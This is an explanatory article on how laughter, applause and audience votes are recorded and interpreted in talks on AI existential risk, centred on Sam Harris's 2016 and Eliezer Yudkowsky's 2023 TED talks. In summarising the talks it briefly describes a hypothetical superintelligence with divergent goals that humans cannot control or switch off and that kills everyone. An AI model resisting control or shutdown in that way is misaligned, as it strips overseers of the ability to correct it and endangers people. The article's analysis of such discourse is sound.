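# Audience laughter, applause and live polls in recorded AI risk talks and debates

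## Which audience reactions survive in recordings of AI risk talks?

Since at least the 2010s, speakers at conferences, debates and universities have warned live audiences that advanced artificial intelligence could end humanity. Many of these events survive as video, captions or transcripts, and some debate organisers also published vote counts. A room reaction is anything the live audience does that a recording or report preserves, whether laughter, applause, silence, raised hands or votes. The best-documented cases are two talks at TED, a non-profit that runs conferences of short talks and puts the videos online for free. The neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris gave one in 2016, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on AI safety since 2001, gave the other in 2023. The records also include the 2023 Munk Debate on AI in Toronto and a 2026 book talk at Harvard.

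Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. These audiences heard, roughly, that companies will keep improving AI because intelligence is so useful, until they build a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Its goals would differ from human goals, people would be unable to control it or switch it off, and it would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of pursuing something else. According to TED's captions for his talk, Harris located the danger in "the slightest divergence between their goals and our own". Neither he nor Yudkowsky supposed that the machine would hate anyone. Yudkowsky added that nobody understands how modern AI systems work inside, and that humanity would have to get the first critical attempt right because nobody would be alive to make a second.

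Laughter and applause are the main audience reactions that survive in recordings of AI risk talks, because both are loud. Laughter usually comes within a second or so of a particular sentence or gesture, which ties it to a moment in the talk. Applause at the end is much less specific, because it responds to the whole performance and is partly politeness. A standing ovation sounds like any other strong applause, so only video or an eyewitness can establish that people stood, and how many did often remains unclear. Silence is even harder to interpret, because listeners who are gripped, unconvinced or not paying attention all sound the same on a recording.

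In a show of hands or a vote, people answer a stated question. A show of hands is a rough poll in which the speaker asks a question and estimates the proportion of raised hands. In a formal debate, the audience votes for or against a motion, the statement that one side defends and the other attacks. Many debate series take this vote both before and after the debate. The swing is the change in a side's share between the two votes, and in many series it decides the winner. A side that climbs from 30 to 38 percent has a swing of eight points and wins such a debate, although 62 percent of the room still votes against it.

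### From the hall to the video

The sound crew is the first of several groups that affect how much laughter survives in a recording. Most TED speakers wear a headset microphone close to the mouth. In AVNetwork's *The Sound-Reinforcement Secrets of TED*, from around the time of the 2013 conference, audio chief Nick Malgieri praised these headsets for rejecting room noise. TED's post-production teams had spent years trying to reduce that noise, but that year they asked for more ambient microphones in the hall so they could selectively add some of it back.

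The loudness of a laugh in a TED video therefore depends partly on how the crew mixed the sound. The crew may have worked differently in 2016 or 2023, but for any talk recorded with a close microphone on the speaker and separate ones for the hall, the volume of laughter in two videos is a poor guide to which audience laughed harder.

Local organisers run TEDx events independently under a licence from TED, so recording practice depends on the organiser. In *Video prep + production*, TED requires a live feed from the speakers' microphones and also tells organisers to put microphones on the hosts and the audience, to get "a feel for the room and the crowd's reactions". Without audience microphones, the recording captures only the laughter that reaches the speaker's headset, and a lively audience can sound unresponsive.

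Silent reactions, such as raised hands, folded arms and people getting to their feet, survive only if a camera captures them. In Streaming Media's 2014 article *How Be Inspired Films Shoots Conferences the TED Way*, the film-maker Chambers described a typical TEDx set-up of four cameras, three with operators and one fixed on a wide shot of the stage. One of the operated cameras can turn round to film faces in the audience, and some organisers put a light blue wash over the seats to make individuals visible. But most of the footage stays on the speaker, and some events have only one camera. Because people watch on small screens, TED's *Video editing* also advises editors to rely mainly on the most engaging shot, usually a medium close-up of the speaker, which leaves out the audience.

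Editors also decide where a talk begins. TED tells them to cut opening salutations and start on the most engaging line available. According to Streaming Media's *How to Build Your Brand with Facebook Video Marketing*, TED's own videos open with titles, then applause, then the speaker, whose introductory words the team typically cuts. Speakers often use those words to thank the host and get an easy first laugh, so viewers may see an audience that is already responsive without knowing why. The opening applause is meant to build momentum for people watching online. It comes before the speaker has said anything about AI, so it isn't evidence of what the audience thought of the argument.

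Cuts later in a talk are harder to spot. Mulholland, a TED editor, wrote in *10 tips for editing video* that the team tries to keep its edits invisible and chooses camera angles to "reconstruct each moment". This is ordinary editing and doesn't suggest that TED invents reactions, but a viewer cannot tell from the finished video alone whether a pause lasted as long in the hall as it does on screen.

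### How captions mark laughter and applause

Most research on a talk begins with its text, so which reactions survive depends as much on the caption rules as on the microphones. A laughter cue is the marker "(Laughter)" in captions or a transcript, with its start and end time where the file gives them. Amara's *OTP Learning Series 06*, a tutorial for the volunteers who transcribe TEDx talks, sets out TED's convention. Volunteers should indicate laughter, music and applause in parentheses for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers, along with any other sound essential to understanding the talk. Each caption should stay on screen for one to seven seconds. For longer applause, the label appears for the first three seconds, and a second label marks where the sound ends.

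According to *Crowdsourcing Subtitling* (Herman, 2016), a thesis on TED's volunteer subtitlers, another rule is that transcribers do not caption the applause at the beginning of a video. That applause is therefore audible in the video but missing from the transcript.

These rules apply to volunteers, but TED supplies the original transcripts for its own talks, according to its *learning the basics*. TEDx volunteers either write a transcript from scratch or correct an automatic draft. The tutorial is therefore good evidence of house style but weaker evidence of how anyone captioned Harris's or Yudkowsky's talks.

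The Harris captions don't fully follow the rules. TED's file has seven laughter cues and a closing "(Applause)", all in the prescribed parentheses. The laughter cues last from a quarter of a second to 3.2 seconds. The shortest is well under the one-second minimum and hardly long enough for an audience to laugh. According to Herman, the online editor that volunteers used in 2016 warned them about captions shorter than 0.7 seconds but not about captions longer than seven seconds. According to TED's *editing your work*, the current editor flags captions shorter than one second or longer than seven, and volunteers must fix flagged problems before they submit.

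The time codes explain the oddity. In five of the seven cases, the laughter cue starts at the exact millisecond the previous line of speech ends and stops at the exact millisecond the next line begins. The cue therefore measures roughly how long Harris stopped talking, which is related to the length of the laugh but not the same. The timing misses any laughter that began before the end of a sentence or continued under the next one, and a pause that outlasted the laughter would count as laughter. The seven cues total about 13 seconds in a talk of just over 14 minutes, but that total could be too high or too low. The final applause cue lasts 4.7 seconds, which is the length of the applause in the edited video and not necessarily how long people clapped in the room.

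The number and position of the cues are more reliable than their length. Seven times, someone listening to the recording heard laughter and thought it worth noting. But the same label, "(Laughter)", covers a few chuckles in the front rows and a roar from the whole hall, as well as both amused and nervous laughter.

### What other transcripts leave out

Outside TED, the same laugh may get a different label or none. The University of Edinburgh's captioning guide (2025) asks for a laughter label only where the clip would otherwise make no sense or a gap would need explaining. It has separate labels for background laughter, the speaker's own laughter, and laughter that drowns out speech. *Style Guide References*, from the transcription company Rev, describes a default style that leaves out laughter. Customers can pay for a verbatim style that includes it, but neither style marks applause. A default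 transcript of a debate could therefore show no sign of a rowdy crowd.

YouTube introduced automatic captions in 2009, and they concentrated on speech, according to *Adding Sound Effect Information to YouTube Captions* (Chaudhuri, 2017). In March 2017 the company added sound labels, generated by a neural network trained on thousands of hours of video. The first three were applause, music and laughter, which were among the sounds that human captioners marked most often, according to the announcement, reposted as *visualizing sound effects* (2017). If a talk's automatic captions date from before March 2017, the absence of laughter in them is not evidence that the audience didn't laugh.

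One widely read transcript of Yudkowsky's TED talk was made with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software. It gives his six minutes of speech in full but includes no laughter, applause or other sign of an audience. The only laugh in the text is one he speaks himself, in a line about how humanity will not get to say "ha-ha, whoops" and try again. Because the transcript carries no information about the audience, it can't show whether people reacted or sat in silence. Checking that requires the video, an unofficial copy of which circulated before TED's own release.

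The short question session after the talk survives as a transcript that a reader copied from YouTube's transcript panel and cleaned up by hand, inviting corrections. When the host asks whether what Yudkowsky describes is really a likely pathway, Yudkowsky asks whether he means the part about the AIs being smarter than he is, then answers "Absolutely." The reader inserted a note here that Yudkowsky pulled a stupid face and the audience laughed. The note makes it more likely that people were laughing at Yudkowsky making fun of his own intelligence. With only a laughter cue, they would have looked like they were laughing at the idea of superhuman AI, because the written answer is a flat assertion of the most alarming premise in the talk. The same reader marked no applause when the host thanked Yudkowsky at the end, so even careful notes added by hand include only the reactions the reader thought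 worth recording.

### Three questions to ask of any reaction

In the exchange above, the audience could have been reacting to at least the claim, the wording, the timing or a facial expression, all within a couple of seconds. Captions show when the audience reacted, but usually only the video can help narrow down why. Votes are hard to interpret because of how the motion is worded. Two people can both vote that AI poses an existential threat when one puts the chance of disaster at 2 percent and the other at 60 percent.

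TED's main conference admits people by application. Herman put attendance at up to 1,200 and the yearly fee at $6,000. The audience is subject to self-selection bias because people who choose to attend differ from the public, and TED also selects among those who apply. Learning what a whole population thinks takes a representative survey, in which researchers draw or weight the sample to match that population.

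A video may leave out audience reactions because of its microphones, camera angles or cuts, and a transcript may omit them because of its style guide or the software that produced it. For votes, organisers may publish percentages without the number of people who voted, and some of the audience may vote at the start and leave before the end, or never vote at all. If those people differ from the ones who answered, the result has nonresponse bias, and it can shift by a few points between the two votes without anyone in the hall having changed their mind.

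## What can laughter and applause reveal about what listeners believe?

Most research on why audiences clap comes from party politics, where speakers want applause and broadcasters record plenty of it. This research matters for AI talks because predictable sentence endings explain a good deal of applause, so loud applause can mean that listeners agree with a sentence or only that they could tell it was about to end.

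In *Our Masters' Voices*, the British sociologist Max Atkinson (1984) compared political speeches to conversation. People usually start talking almost as soon as someone else stops, because they can predict when a sentence will end. Timing is harder for an audience, since everyone must start together and nobody wants to clap alone. Atkinson argued that effective speakers help by using forms whose endings are easy to predict. One is the three-part list, and Bull's (2016) review of this research, *Claps and Claptrap*, gives the example of Tony Blair's 1996 promise of "education, education and education". The "and" let listeners predict that the third item, and the moment to clap, was next. Another is the contrast, whose second half echoes the first in wording and length, so listeners can anticipate where it will stop. Blair also got applause for a contrast when he spoke of health care based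 on "need not wealth".

Atkinson had chosen his examples, so they could have been unrepresentative. Heritage and Greatbatch (1986) checked this in *Generating applause* by analysing 476 speeches from the 1981 British party conferences. According to Bull, contrasts preceded 33.2 percent of the collective applause and lists preceded 12.6 percent. Adding five more forms, such as posing a puzzle and then solving it, brought the total to 68 percent.

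Those figures are shares of applause, not success rates, so a form that speakers used constantly would top the list even if it rarely worked. A comparison within one kind of message is more informative. Audiences applauded 71 percent of attacks on opponents that used one of the seven forms, but only 29 percent of attacks phrased in other ways. Speakers may save their best phrasing for their most popular lines, which would exaggerate the difference, but Heritage and Greatbatch found that the link between form and applause was broadly independent of the message's popularity.

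Delivery also made a large difference. The researchers checked whether speakers looked at the audience, raised their voice, changed rhythm or gestured near the end of a message. Audiences applauded more than half of the messages with at least two of these features, a quarter of those with one, and under 5 percent of those with none.

Listeners sometimes clap for content alone. Blair once got applause halfway through a sentence, on the words "join a trade union", when neither his phrasing nor his manner suggested he was about to stop. In a set of 15 conference speeches that Bull describes, 14 percent of the applause was uninvited like this. Three-quarters of that followed a contrast or other device that the audience seems to have mistaken for an invitation to clap, so about 3.5 percent of all applause was a response to content without any such prompt. Applause that interrupts a sentence is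 therefore better evidence of agreement than applause at the end of one, but it is rare.

Researchers have also compared audience reactions with votes. Bull reports that among 18 candidates in Japan's 2009 general election, those who drew more applause, laughter and cheering did not do significantly better at the polls. In ten speeches by Barack Obama and Mitt Romney in five swing states in 2012, however, audience reactions correlated with votes at 0.67. The Japanese meetings mostly attracted the candidate's existing supporters, so a warm reception was normal and not very informative, whereas the American audiences were not pre-selected. Even in the American case, applause may not mean that the speeches persuaded anyone, since a candidate who is already popular in a state is likely to draw friendlier crowds.

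### How clapping spreads through a room

Listeners don't need a contrast or a list to know that they should applaud at the end of a talk, but they still have to coordinate when to start and stop. For *The dynamics of audience applause* (2013), Mann, Faria and colleagues filmed 107 students at the University of Leeds in six groups of 13 to 20. Each group heard two seven-minute presentations about biology. The researchers asked the students to take notes on the presenter's body language, so that they wouldn't think about their own clapping, and told them to applaud at the end because the presenters were volunteers. All but three did.

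On average, the first clap came 2.1 seconds after the talk ended, and the last person to join in started 2.9 seconds after that. The applause lasted 6.1 seconds from the first person starting to the last person stopping.

Mann and colleagues then compared several explanations by calculating how probable each one made the filmed sequence of starts and stops. The best explanation for starting was one of the simplest. Once someone has clapped, each person who hasn't started does so at a rate of 2.15 per second multiplied by the share of the audience that has. If one person in 20 has started, and that share stays the same for a second, each of the others has about a 10 percent chance of joining in during that second. If half the audience has started, the chance is about 66 percent. Whether people in the next seats were clapping made no additional difference, probably because listeners respond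 to the overall volume.

People also influenced each other's decision to stop clapping. They became somewhat more likely to stop the longer they had clapped, but the share of others who had already stopped mattered much more. Mann and colleagues simulated a 20-person audience 10,000 times with identical settings. People usually clapped between 9 and 15 times each, but in some rounds they averaged more than 30 because, by chance, nobody stopped early enough to prompt the others to stop.

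The model predicts the very long rounds of applause, but the 12 real rounds all fell within its ordinary range. The experiment also can't show how much longer people would clap for an outstanding talk, since these were student presentations and the researchers had asked for applause. But it does show that applause can vary in length even when the audience's opinion doesn't. Who attends also matters, because students who were quick to start clapping after one presentation tended to be quick after the other.

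Atkinson wrote on his blog that a normal burst of applause lasts about eight seconds across many settings and several cultures. He said that anything under seven seconds sounds feeble and anything over nine sounds unusually enthusiastic. The Leeds applause would count as feeble by that standard, although nearly everyone in the room took part.

### What makes people laugh?

Laughter may be a better sign than applause that a listener is involved, because it is harder to produce on purpose. *Candidate Performance and Observable Audience Response*, a study of the first Clinton–Trump debate in 2016, suggests that applause may be less reliable because it takes only hand and arm movements, while laughter also involves the voice, the face and a change in emotional state. But involvement is not the same as belief, and people laugh for many reasons besides finding something funny.

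The psychologist Robert Provine observed 1,200 episodes of laughter in public places. Only 10 to 15 percent of the remarks just before a laugh were even remotely humorous. A typical remark was "I've got to go now." The Independent's *Ivory Towers* reported that laughter interrupted what someone was saying in only 0.8 percent of cases.

*Robert Provine* (Scott, Cai and Billing, 2022), a review of research on laughter, describes laughter as a way to show affection, agreement or understanding as well as amusement. Provine found that people laugh about 30 times more often in company than alone, and often only because someone else has laughed. They may not realise this, so even interviewing an audience member straight after a talk might not reveal why they laughed.

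Provine's percentages don't apply directly to a lecture hall. In the conversations he studied, speakers laughed 46 percent more than listeners, but people on stage often plan jokes and deliver them with a straight face. The share of laughs that follow an intended joke is probably much higher at a conference than in casual conversation.

Gail Jefferson, a founder of conversation analysis (the close study of recorded talk), showed how one person's laugh can invite another's. *Emotion in languaging* quotes her description of a speaker who signals that laughter is appropriate by laughing, "and recipient thereupon laughs". If the listener doesn't join in, the speaker's laugh is much shorter.

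Jefferson, Sacks and Schegloff applied this idea to rude or shocking remarks in *Notes on laughter in the pursuit of intimacy*. Someone who makes such a remark is offering to treat the conversation as relaxed and intimate. Listeners can laugh, reply with something worse, pretend not to notice or refuse. In one recording, a man called Ken compares a jacket to diarrhoea, and his listener is silent for 0.8 seconds. Ken laughs, insists that it's no joke and says how horrible the jacket is. After another second of silence, the listener changes the subject.

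Like Ken's remark, a joke about human extinction breaks a convention, in this case one about how to discuss mass death. A listener who laughs accepts that the speaker can joke about the subject, but the laugh doesn't show how likely the listener thinks extinction is. A listener who stays silent may accept the warning and object only to the joke.

Speakers can also invite laughter without laughing themselves. In *Invitations to Laughter*, Wells (2007) analysed 13 televised stand-up performances and found that methods designed for coding political applause accounted for many of the audience's responses. Speakers can therefore use a contrast to prompt laughter as well as applause.

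### Laughing with the speaker or at the speaker

*Laughing at and laughing with* (Glenn, 2009) summarises a study of the 1988 US presidential debates by the sociologist Steven Clayman. Clayman classed 24 of 174 audience laughs as disaffiliative, meaning that the audience was distancing itself from the speaker. Of those 24, he labelled only 12 outright disaffiliative laughter and four equivocal.

Clayman distinguished friendly from hostile laughter by looking at the surrounding talk. Friendly laughter tended to follow an attack on the other candidate that the speaker had marked as humorous, for instance by warning that a joke was coming or using a far-fetched comparison. The speaker would then hesitate briefly, which left room for the laugh. Hostile laughter followed self-praise that candidates had meant seriously but the audience treated as a joke.

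An audience laughing at the idea of AI risk would fit that second pattern, in which people laugh at a serious statement to treat it as preposterous. *Don't make me laugh* (Clift, 2016) examines this kind of laughter in family conversations and broadcast interviews and finds it highly disaffiliative, meaning that it sets the person laughing against the speaker. It would be evidence of disbelief only if the speaker had not been joking.

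The two kinds of laughter can also overlap. As Glenn told Emerson College (2018), "you can laugh with some people at other people". For example, an audience might join a speaker in laughing at an AI company's safety plan, which would suggest that listeners find the plan inadequate and perhaps that they take the danger seriously.

### Is there such a thing as nervous laughter?

There is little evidence that fear makes audiences laugh, although people often attribute laughter after a frightening statement to nerves. Two findings suggest that anxiety tends to suppress laughter. According to Scott and colleagues, anxiety inhibits rats' responses to tickling, and people with social anxiety report laughing more after a moderate amount of alcohol, which reduces anxiety. Neither finding involves people hearing about a danger.

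Conversation researchers have documented laughter that helps people through awkward moments. Jefferson found that people describing their troubles laugh to show they are coping, according to *Understanding mixed emotions in organized helping through emotionography*. The same review describes a caller who laughs while calling a child a "porker", which softens the insult and shows the caller knows it may be inappropriate. The thesis *Why we laugh when nothing's funny* uses the term "coping laughter" for attempts to correct, reframe or distract from something unwelcome in a conversation.

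In the clearest examples, the person with the trouble is the one who laughs. Samtalegrammatik's *Laughter as a means to downplay* transcribes a Danish conversation in which Lisbeth laughs as she finishes explaining that a treatment was working until her money ran out. Lars, her listener, doesn't laugh and answers with a serious "yes". If audiences behaved like Lars, a sympathetic audience would stay quiet after a speaker says something grim.

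Unlike Lars, listeners to a talk about extinction are hearing about their own trouble, because the speaker is telling them that they might die. They could laugh for the same reason Lisbeth did, so discomfort is a reasonable explanation for some laughs. But the research does not support treating such laughter as a distinct reflex that danger sets off, or assuming that a laugh after bad news must be anxious.

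### Reading a laugh after a grim sentence

The clues in a recording are usually when and how the laugh starts, what the speaker does around it, and what they say next.

| Possible reason | Start of the laugh | Speaker's behaviour | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised joke | Quick burst, sometimes before the sentence ends | Joke-like wording; leaves a pause or smiles | Speaker adds to the joke or moves on |
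| Discomfort | Thin and scattered | Serious wording and expression | The room soon goes quiet |
| Disbelief | Follows a claim the speaker meant seriously | Looks surprised or presses on | Speaker defends the claim; laughter or heckling may return |
| Politeness | Comes after the speaker smiles or waits | Clearly expects a laugh | Laughter stops as soon as the speaker resumes |
| Contagion | A few people begin and others join | May do nothing to encourage it | Laughter swells or restarts without a new joke |

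Some of these clues are better established than others. *The effects of processing and sequence organization* notes that listeners often time a laugh to the moment they recognise what is funny, which can come before the end of a sentence. The distinction between a burst and a gradual build-up comes from Clayman's work on clapping and booing. Bull explains that a burst suggests many people decided independently, while a staggered start suggests they were waiting for one another. The signs of discomfort and politeness are extrapolated from conversation, so they deserve less weight.

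The timing and loudness of a laugh can mislead even in conversation. *Laughter and culture* describes an analysis of 9 pairs of French or Mandarin speakers and 21 pairs of British English speakers. Neither how aroused a laugh sounded nor when it came relative to the thing being laughed at predicted its purpose. The wording of the sentence that drew the laugh and the speaker's next line are usually more informative than the laugh's sound.

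Unlike the other explanations, contagion cannot explain why the first person laughed, though it can explain why most of the others did. Two people might laugh in disbelief, and 200 others might join in because they think they missed a joke.

In an invented example, a speaker at a conference for pension managers says, "I think AI could kill everyone within 20 years, so I've stopped paying into my pension," and the audience laughs.

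If the laugh begins as a burst on the word "pension" and the speaker smiles, waits and apologises to the sponsors, the best explanation is that the audience recognised a joke. The punchline depends on who is in the room, and the apology confirms that the speaker meant it to be funny. If only a few people laugh at first and the rest join over the next two seconds, contagion probably made the laugh larger, but the joke still explains how it began.

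The speaker might then add immediately, without smiling, "I'm serious. I cancelled it in March." If the room goes silent, many listeners had probably taken the first sentence as a joke and have just learned that it wasn't one. The silence would also fit discomfort, especially if the original laugh was weak. If people laugh harder and someone shouts "Come on!", disbelief becomes much more likely. Louder laughter alone would be ambiguous, because listeners may take a deadpan follow-up as a second joke.

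How much the laugh reveals about belief depends on which of these explanations is right. In a hypothetical audience of 200 people, half of whom think the danger is real, perhaps 50 believers and 60 doubters laugh if the line works as a joke. Someone laughing then has a 55 percent chance of being a doubter, barely above the 50 percent chance for anyone in the hall. If people laugh because the claim strikes them as ridiculous, perhaps 5 believers and 60 doubters laugh, and the chance rises to 92 percent.

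## What did the audience laugh at in Sam Harris's 2016 TED talk?

Harris spoke in June 2016 at TEDSummit, one of TED's own conferences, according to TED's page for the talk. TED had put the video online by early October, when Davey's *Sam Harris TED Talk* (2016) summarised it for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. By May 2024 the video had about 6.2 million views on TED's site.

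In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris challenges anyone who finds superintelligence far-fetched to say which of three assumptions is wrong. The first is that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems. Brains are made of atoms, so matter can evidently produce flexible, general intelligence. Harris had credited this intelligence to the "salty porridge" inside our heads in a short 2015 essay, *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* The second assumption is that people will keep improving their machines, because intelligence is so valuable. The speed doesn't matter, since any continued progress eventually leads to superintelligence. The third is that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence, so machines that keep improving will surpass us and continue to improve.

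If all three assumptions hold, someone will eventually build a superintelligence, but they don't establish when, or that it would be dangerous. Harris's case for the danger relies on a further claim about goals, which he illustrates with ants. People don't hate ants, but they wipe them out without a second thought to put up a building. He also argues that a machine no cleverer than a team of Stanford researchers, but running a million times faster, would do 20,000 years of their work in a week. A listener could accept all of this and still think the builders will get the machine's goals right.

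### The seven laughs in order

The first laughter cue comes at 2:09, when Harris suggests that Justin Bieber becoming president of the United States could stop progress in AI. He has already suggested a nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid impact, pausing for 1.4 to 2 seconds after each. The joke is about Bieber, and perhaps also American politics in an election year. Harris then returns to his argument that only the worst event in human history could stop progress for good.

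The captions mark no laughter for the next four and a half minutes, while Harris describes self-improving machines, the ants and most of his assumptions. They then mark laughter three times within ten seconds. The first laugh comes after Harris presents a scale of intelligence with the mathematician John von Neumann, then "you and me", then a chicken (6:45). The second comes after he says "Sorry, a chicken" (6:50).

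The Japanese subtitles in a bilingual transcript of Harris's talk explain the apology, which is unclear from the English transcript. They translate it roughly as "Sorry, the chicken is around here." Harris had apparently shown the chicken uncomfortably close to the humans and then moved it further away. He gets another laugh when he adds that there is no reason to make the talk more depressing than it needs to be (6:54). The chicken joke is about human vanity, including the audience's, and the follow-up is about how gloomy the talk is.

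This joke is the closest to Harris's central argument, because he is about to say that the scale extends far beyond von Neumann and that machines will explore it. The audience laughs before he says this, while humans are still near the top of the scale. The captions show no laughter after he says that machines will exceed us in ways we can't imagine.

At 8:51 the audience laughs at Harris's description of a future in which everything has gone right. A safe superintelligence does all the work, leaving humans free to play Frisbee and give each other massages. With some LSD and questionable clothes, Harris says, the whole world could be like Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert. The joke mocks a utopia of endless leisure, and possibly any festival-goers in the hall. There is no laughter cue less than half a minute later, when Harris says that under current economic arrangements a few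 trillionaires could prosper while everyone else would be "free to starve".

The last two laughs come when Harris mocks people who offer reassurance. He quotes an unnamed researcher who compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The audience laughs when he calls this the Silicon Valley version of "don't worry your pretty little head about it" (10:26). The final laugh (12:25) comes when he responds to the idea that AI will share our values because we will connect it to our brains. He says people usually have to work out a technology's safety problems before "you stick it inside your head".

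The Mars comparison is itself a joke about people who worry about AI. Harris leaves about 1.2 seconds after it, nearly as long as the gap that contains the second chicken laugh, but the captions mark laughter only after his retort. If most of the audience had thought AI risk was absurd, the Mars line would have been the obvious place to laugh. This is probably the best evidence in the captions that the audience agreed with Harris, but it is weak. He had just described such reassurances as among the most frightening things he hears, so listeners knew which side he wanted them to take. They could also have disliked the researcher's condescension and still agreed that superintelligence was a century away.

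### How much laughter was there?

Seven laughter cues is an ordinary number for a TED talk. *Predicting Audience's Laughter Using Convolutional Neural Network* (2017) used 4,726 sentences with laughter from 1,192 TED transcripts, or about four per talk. *A Study on Instructional Humor* (Shoda and Yamanaka, 2021) counted the cues in talks lasting 15 to 20 minutes and found an average of about 13 in the 50 most popular and about four in the 50 least popular. Harris's talk lasted just over 14 minutes, and its count falls between those averages even after adjusting for its shorter length.

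The timing of the laughs was less typical. Shoda and Yamanaka found that laughter was most common early in a talk and tapered off, but Harris got only one captioned laugh in his first six and a half minutes. Three of the seven captioned laughs came from the chicken and its follow-up, so the audience laughed at fewer than seven separate jokes.

Two versions of the captions mark laughter at the same points but give it different lengths. The 13-second total comes from TED's captions on the subtitling site Amara, which are missing several words and look like a draft. In a version with those errors corrected, the total is about 12 seconds.

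| Laughter after | Cue length, rough version | Cue length, corrected version | Gap between spoken lines, corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bieber as president | 2.4 s | 2.3 s | 4.5 s |
| The chicken | 1.6 s | 1.9 s | 2.0 s |
| "Sorry, a chicken" | 0.3 s | 1.3 s | 1.3 s |
| A less depressing talk | 2.4 s | 1.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Burning Man | 3.2 s | 1.6 s | 3.4 s |
| "Pretty little head" | 1.3 s | 1.3 s | 1.4 s |
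| Brain implants | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.1 s |

The Burning Man joke has the longest laugh in the rough version, but the Bieber joke does in the corrected one, where the Burning Man cue is half as long. The gaps in speech add up to about 17 seconds, so total laughter could be longer than in either version if people laughed throughout each pause.

Neither set of times is an acoustic measurement. In the corrected version, all seven laughter cues begin exactly 24 milliseconds after the previous caption ends. Real laughter would not be so evenly timed, so the spacing must come from the captioning software or an editor.

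### What happened after the frightening lines?

No laughter cue follows Harris's plain statements that AI could destroy us. About 30 seconds into the talk, he says that progress in AI "could ultimately destroy us". At about 3:22, he says that a slight difference between the machines' goals and ours could do so.

In the first case, the next caption starts almost immediately, so the audience had hardly any time to laugh. In the second, there is a 1.2-second gap, but the captions mark no reaction. This is evidence that the audience didn't openly ridicule the claim, but not that they accepted it, because polite sceptics would have been quiet too.

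Harris delivers a more ambiguous line just before the 90-second mark. After complaining that people can't summon an appropriate emotional response to the danger, he admits, "I am unable to marshal this response, and I'm giving this talk." This sounds like a joke at his own expense, and some listeners may well have chuckled.

Neither version of the captions marks any laughter there. The corrected version has a 1.8-second gap before the next line, long enough for a short laugh. But Harris leaves the same gap after "A global pandemic?" and a slightly longer one after "An asteroid impact?", so the pause may just be his normal delivery. The only way to check whether a few people laughed is to listen to the recording, and even then, the microphones might not have picked up a quiet laugh.

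### Is enjoying the subject part of the problem?

Early in the talk, Harris predicts that most of the audience will find what he describes "kind of cool" rather than scary. If he convinced them that their grandchildren would probably live through a global famine, he says, they wouldn't think, "I like this TED Talk." Famine isn't fun, but "death by science fiction" is, and he thinks that enjoyment should worry them.

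He returns to the point near the end with an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Harris says that if aliens sent a message that they would arrive in 50 years, people would feel more urgency than they now feel about AI.

Harris argues that people enjoy thinking about AI catastrophe in a way that they don't enjoy thinking about famine, and that this enjoyment takes the place of the fear that would make them act. The audience laughed within a minute or so of his warning about having fun, but they were laughing about Justin Bieber, so the laughter is weak evidence for his claim. Laughter at the prospect of extinction would be much better evidence, and the captions show none.

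The laughter also can't show that people react differently to AI than to famine, because there is no famine talk to compare it with. If Harris had given one with the same number of equally good jokes and that audience had also laughed seven times, the laughter at TEDSummit would not be evidence of a special reaction to AI. He would have a stronger case if the famine audience had not laughed, although people might simply think it is in worse taste to joke about famine.

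People can also laugh when they are afraid. When annotators for *SMILE* (2023), a dataset of laughter in videos, had to choose between released tension and hostility, they mostly chose released tension for TED talks. If that was true of Harris's audience, some of the people who laughed may have felt the unease he said was missing. The captions don't show who felt uneasy and who was just enjoying the talk.

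The laughter may show only that Harris's jokes worked, since the evidence mostly suggests that he planned them. The Bieber line breaks a pattern he set up with three serious examples, and the chicken joke seems to have depended on a slide he had prepared. It would be unfair to write jokes for an audience and then treat its laughter as a sign that it isn't taking the subject seriously.

The reply is slightly overstated, because a joke has to suit its audience to work. The laughs about reassuring researchers and brain implants show that at least some listeners were willing to see those people as ridiculous. If the jokes made the talk more enjoyable, they may have contributed to the problem Harris describes, though the laughter can't show whether the jokes made anyone less worried.

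The jokes were also easy to remove. NPR's *Sam Harris* (2017), a segment of the radio programme TED Radio Hour broadcast that September, combined an interview with long excerpts from the talk. NPR's transcript includes none of the lines that made the audience laugh, and it marks only one audience reaction, the applause at the end. The excerpt about the best possible future goes straight from the end of most intellectual work to how Russia or China might respond. It leaves out the joke about Burning Man, and the argument still makes sense.

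In the interview, with no audience present, Harris repeated that he was "freaked out by my inability" to summon the right emotional response. His evidence that the response is missing therefore came partly from his own experience, which doesn't depend on whether anyone at TEDSummit laughed.

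## How should the reaction to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 TED talk be read?

Harris seems to have planned his jokes and left pauses after them, whereas Yudkowsky wrote his TED talk in a few days and had six minutes to give it, without slides. He opened by telling the Vancouver audience that AI was moving so fast he had only learned on Friday that he needed to be there. The conference ran from 17 to 21 April 2023, and Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) included his talk in its coverage of the first days, so he had about four days to prepare.

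Yudkowsky said several things the audience could have been reacting to. He said that companies would build something smarter than humanity after "zero to two" more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He said he couldn't predict how it would win a conflict with humans, just as he could predict that a listener would lose at chess to the program Stockfish but not how. He then called for an international ban on large AI training runs. Countries would track AI chip sales, monitor data centres, and be willing to risk a shooting conflict to destroy an unmonitored one. He added that he didn't expect this to happen and that he expected everyone to die.

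A listener could believe Yudkowsky's warning but reject the ban he proposed, or reject both and still admire him for coming. Laughter and applause don't show which of these responses a listener had, which is partly why viewers of the same video disagreed so much about how the audience had taken the talk.

### Three releases of one talk

TED first put a recording behind a paywall on its conference website. In early May, a TEDx channel from India posted it publicly, apparently by mistake. The pseudonymous writer bayesed, in *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), shared the video on 7 May, along with Yudkowsky's comment that his "Sudden Unexpected TED Talk" had gone up early. The video soon became private, though an unofficial copy stayed online. TED released the talk in July as *Will superintelligent AI end the world?*

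TED lists the official video as 10 minutes and 32 seconds long. A viewer who transcribed the question session put its start at 5:42, so it takes up nearly half the video.

The early upload affected how people judged the talk. Some viewers mistook it for a TEDx talk, where they expected less polish and a less important audience. One called it perhaps the worst TEDx talk they had seen. Another worked out from the conference programme that it came from the main event, and said the audience looked more like people from British Columbia than from Jharkhand, India.

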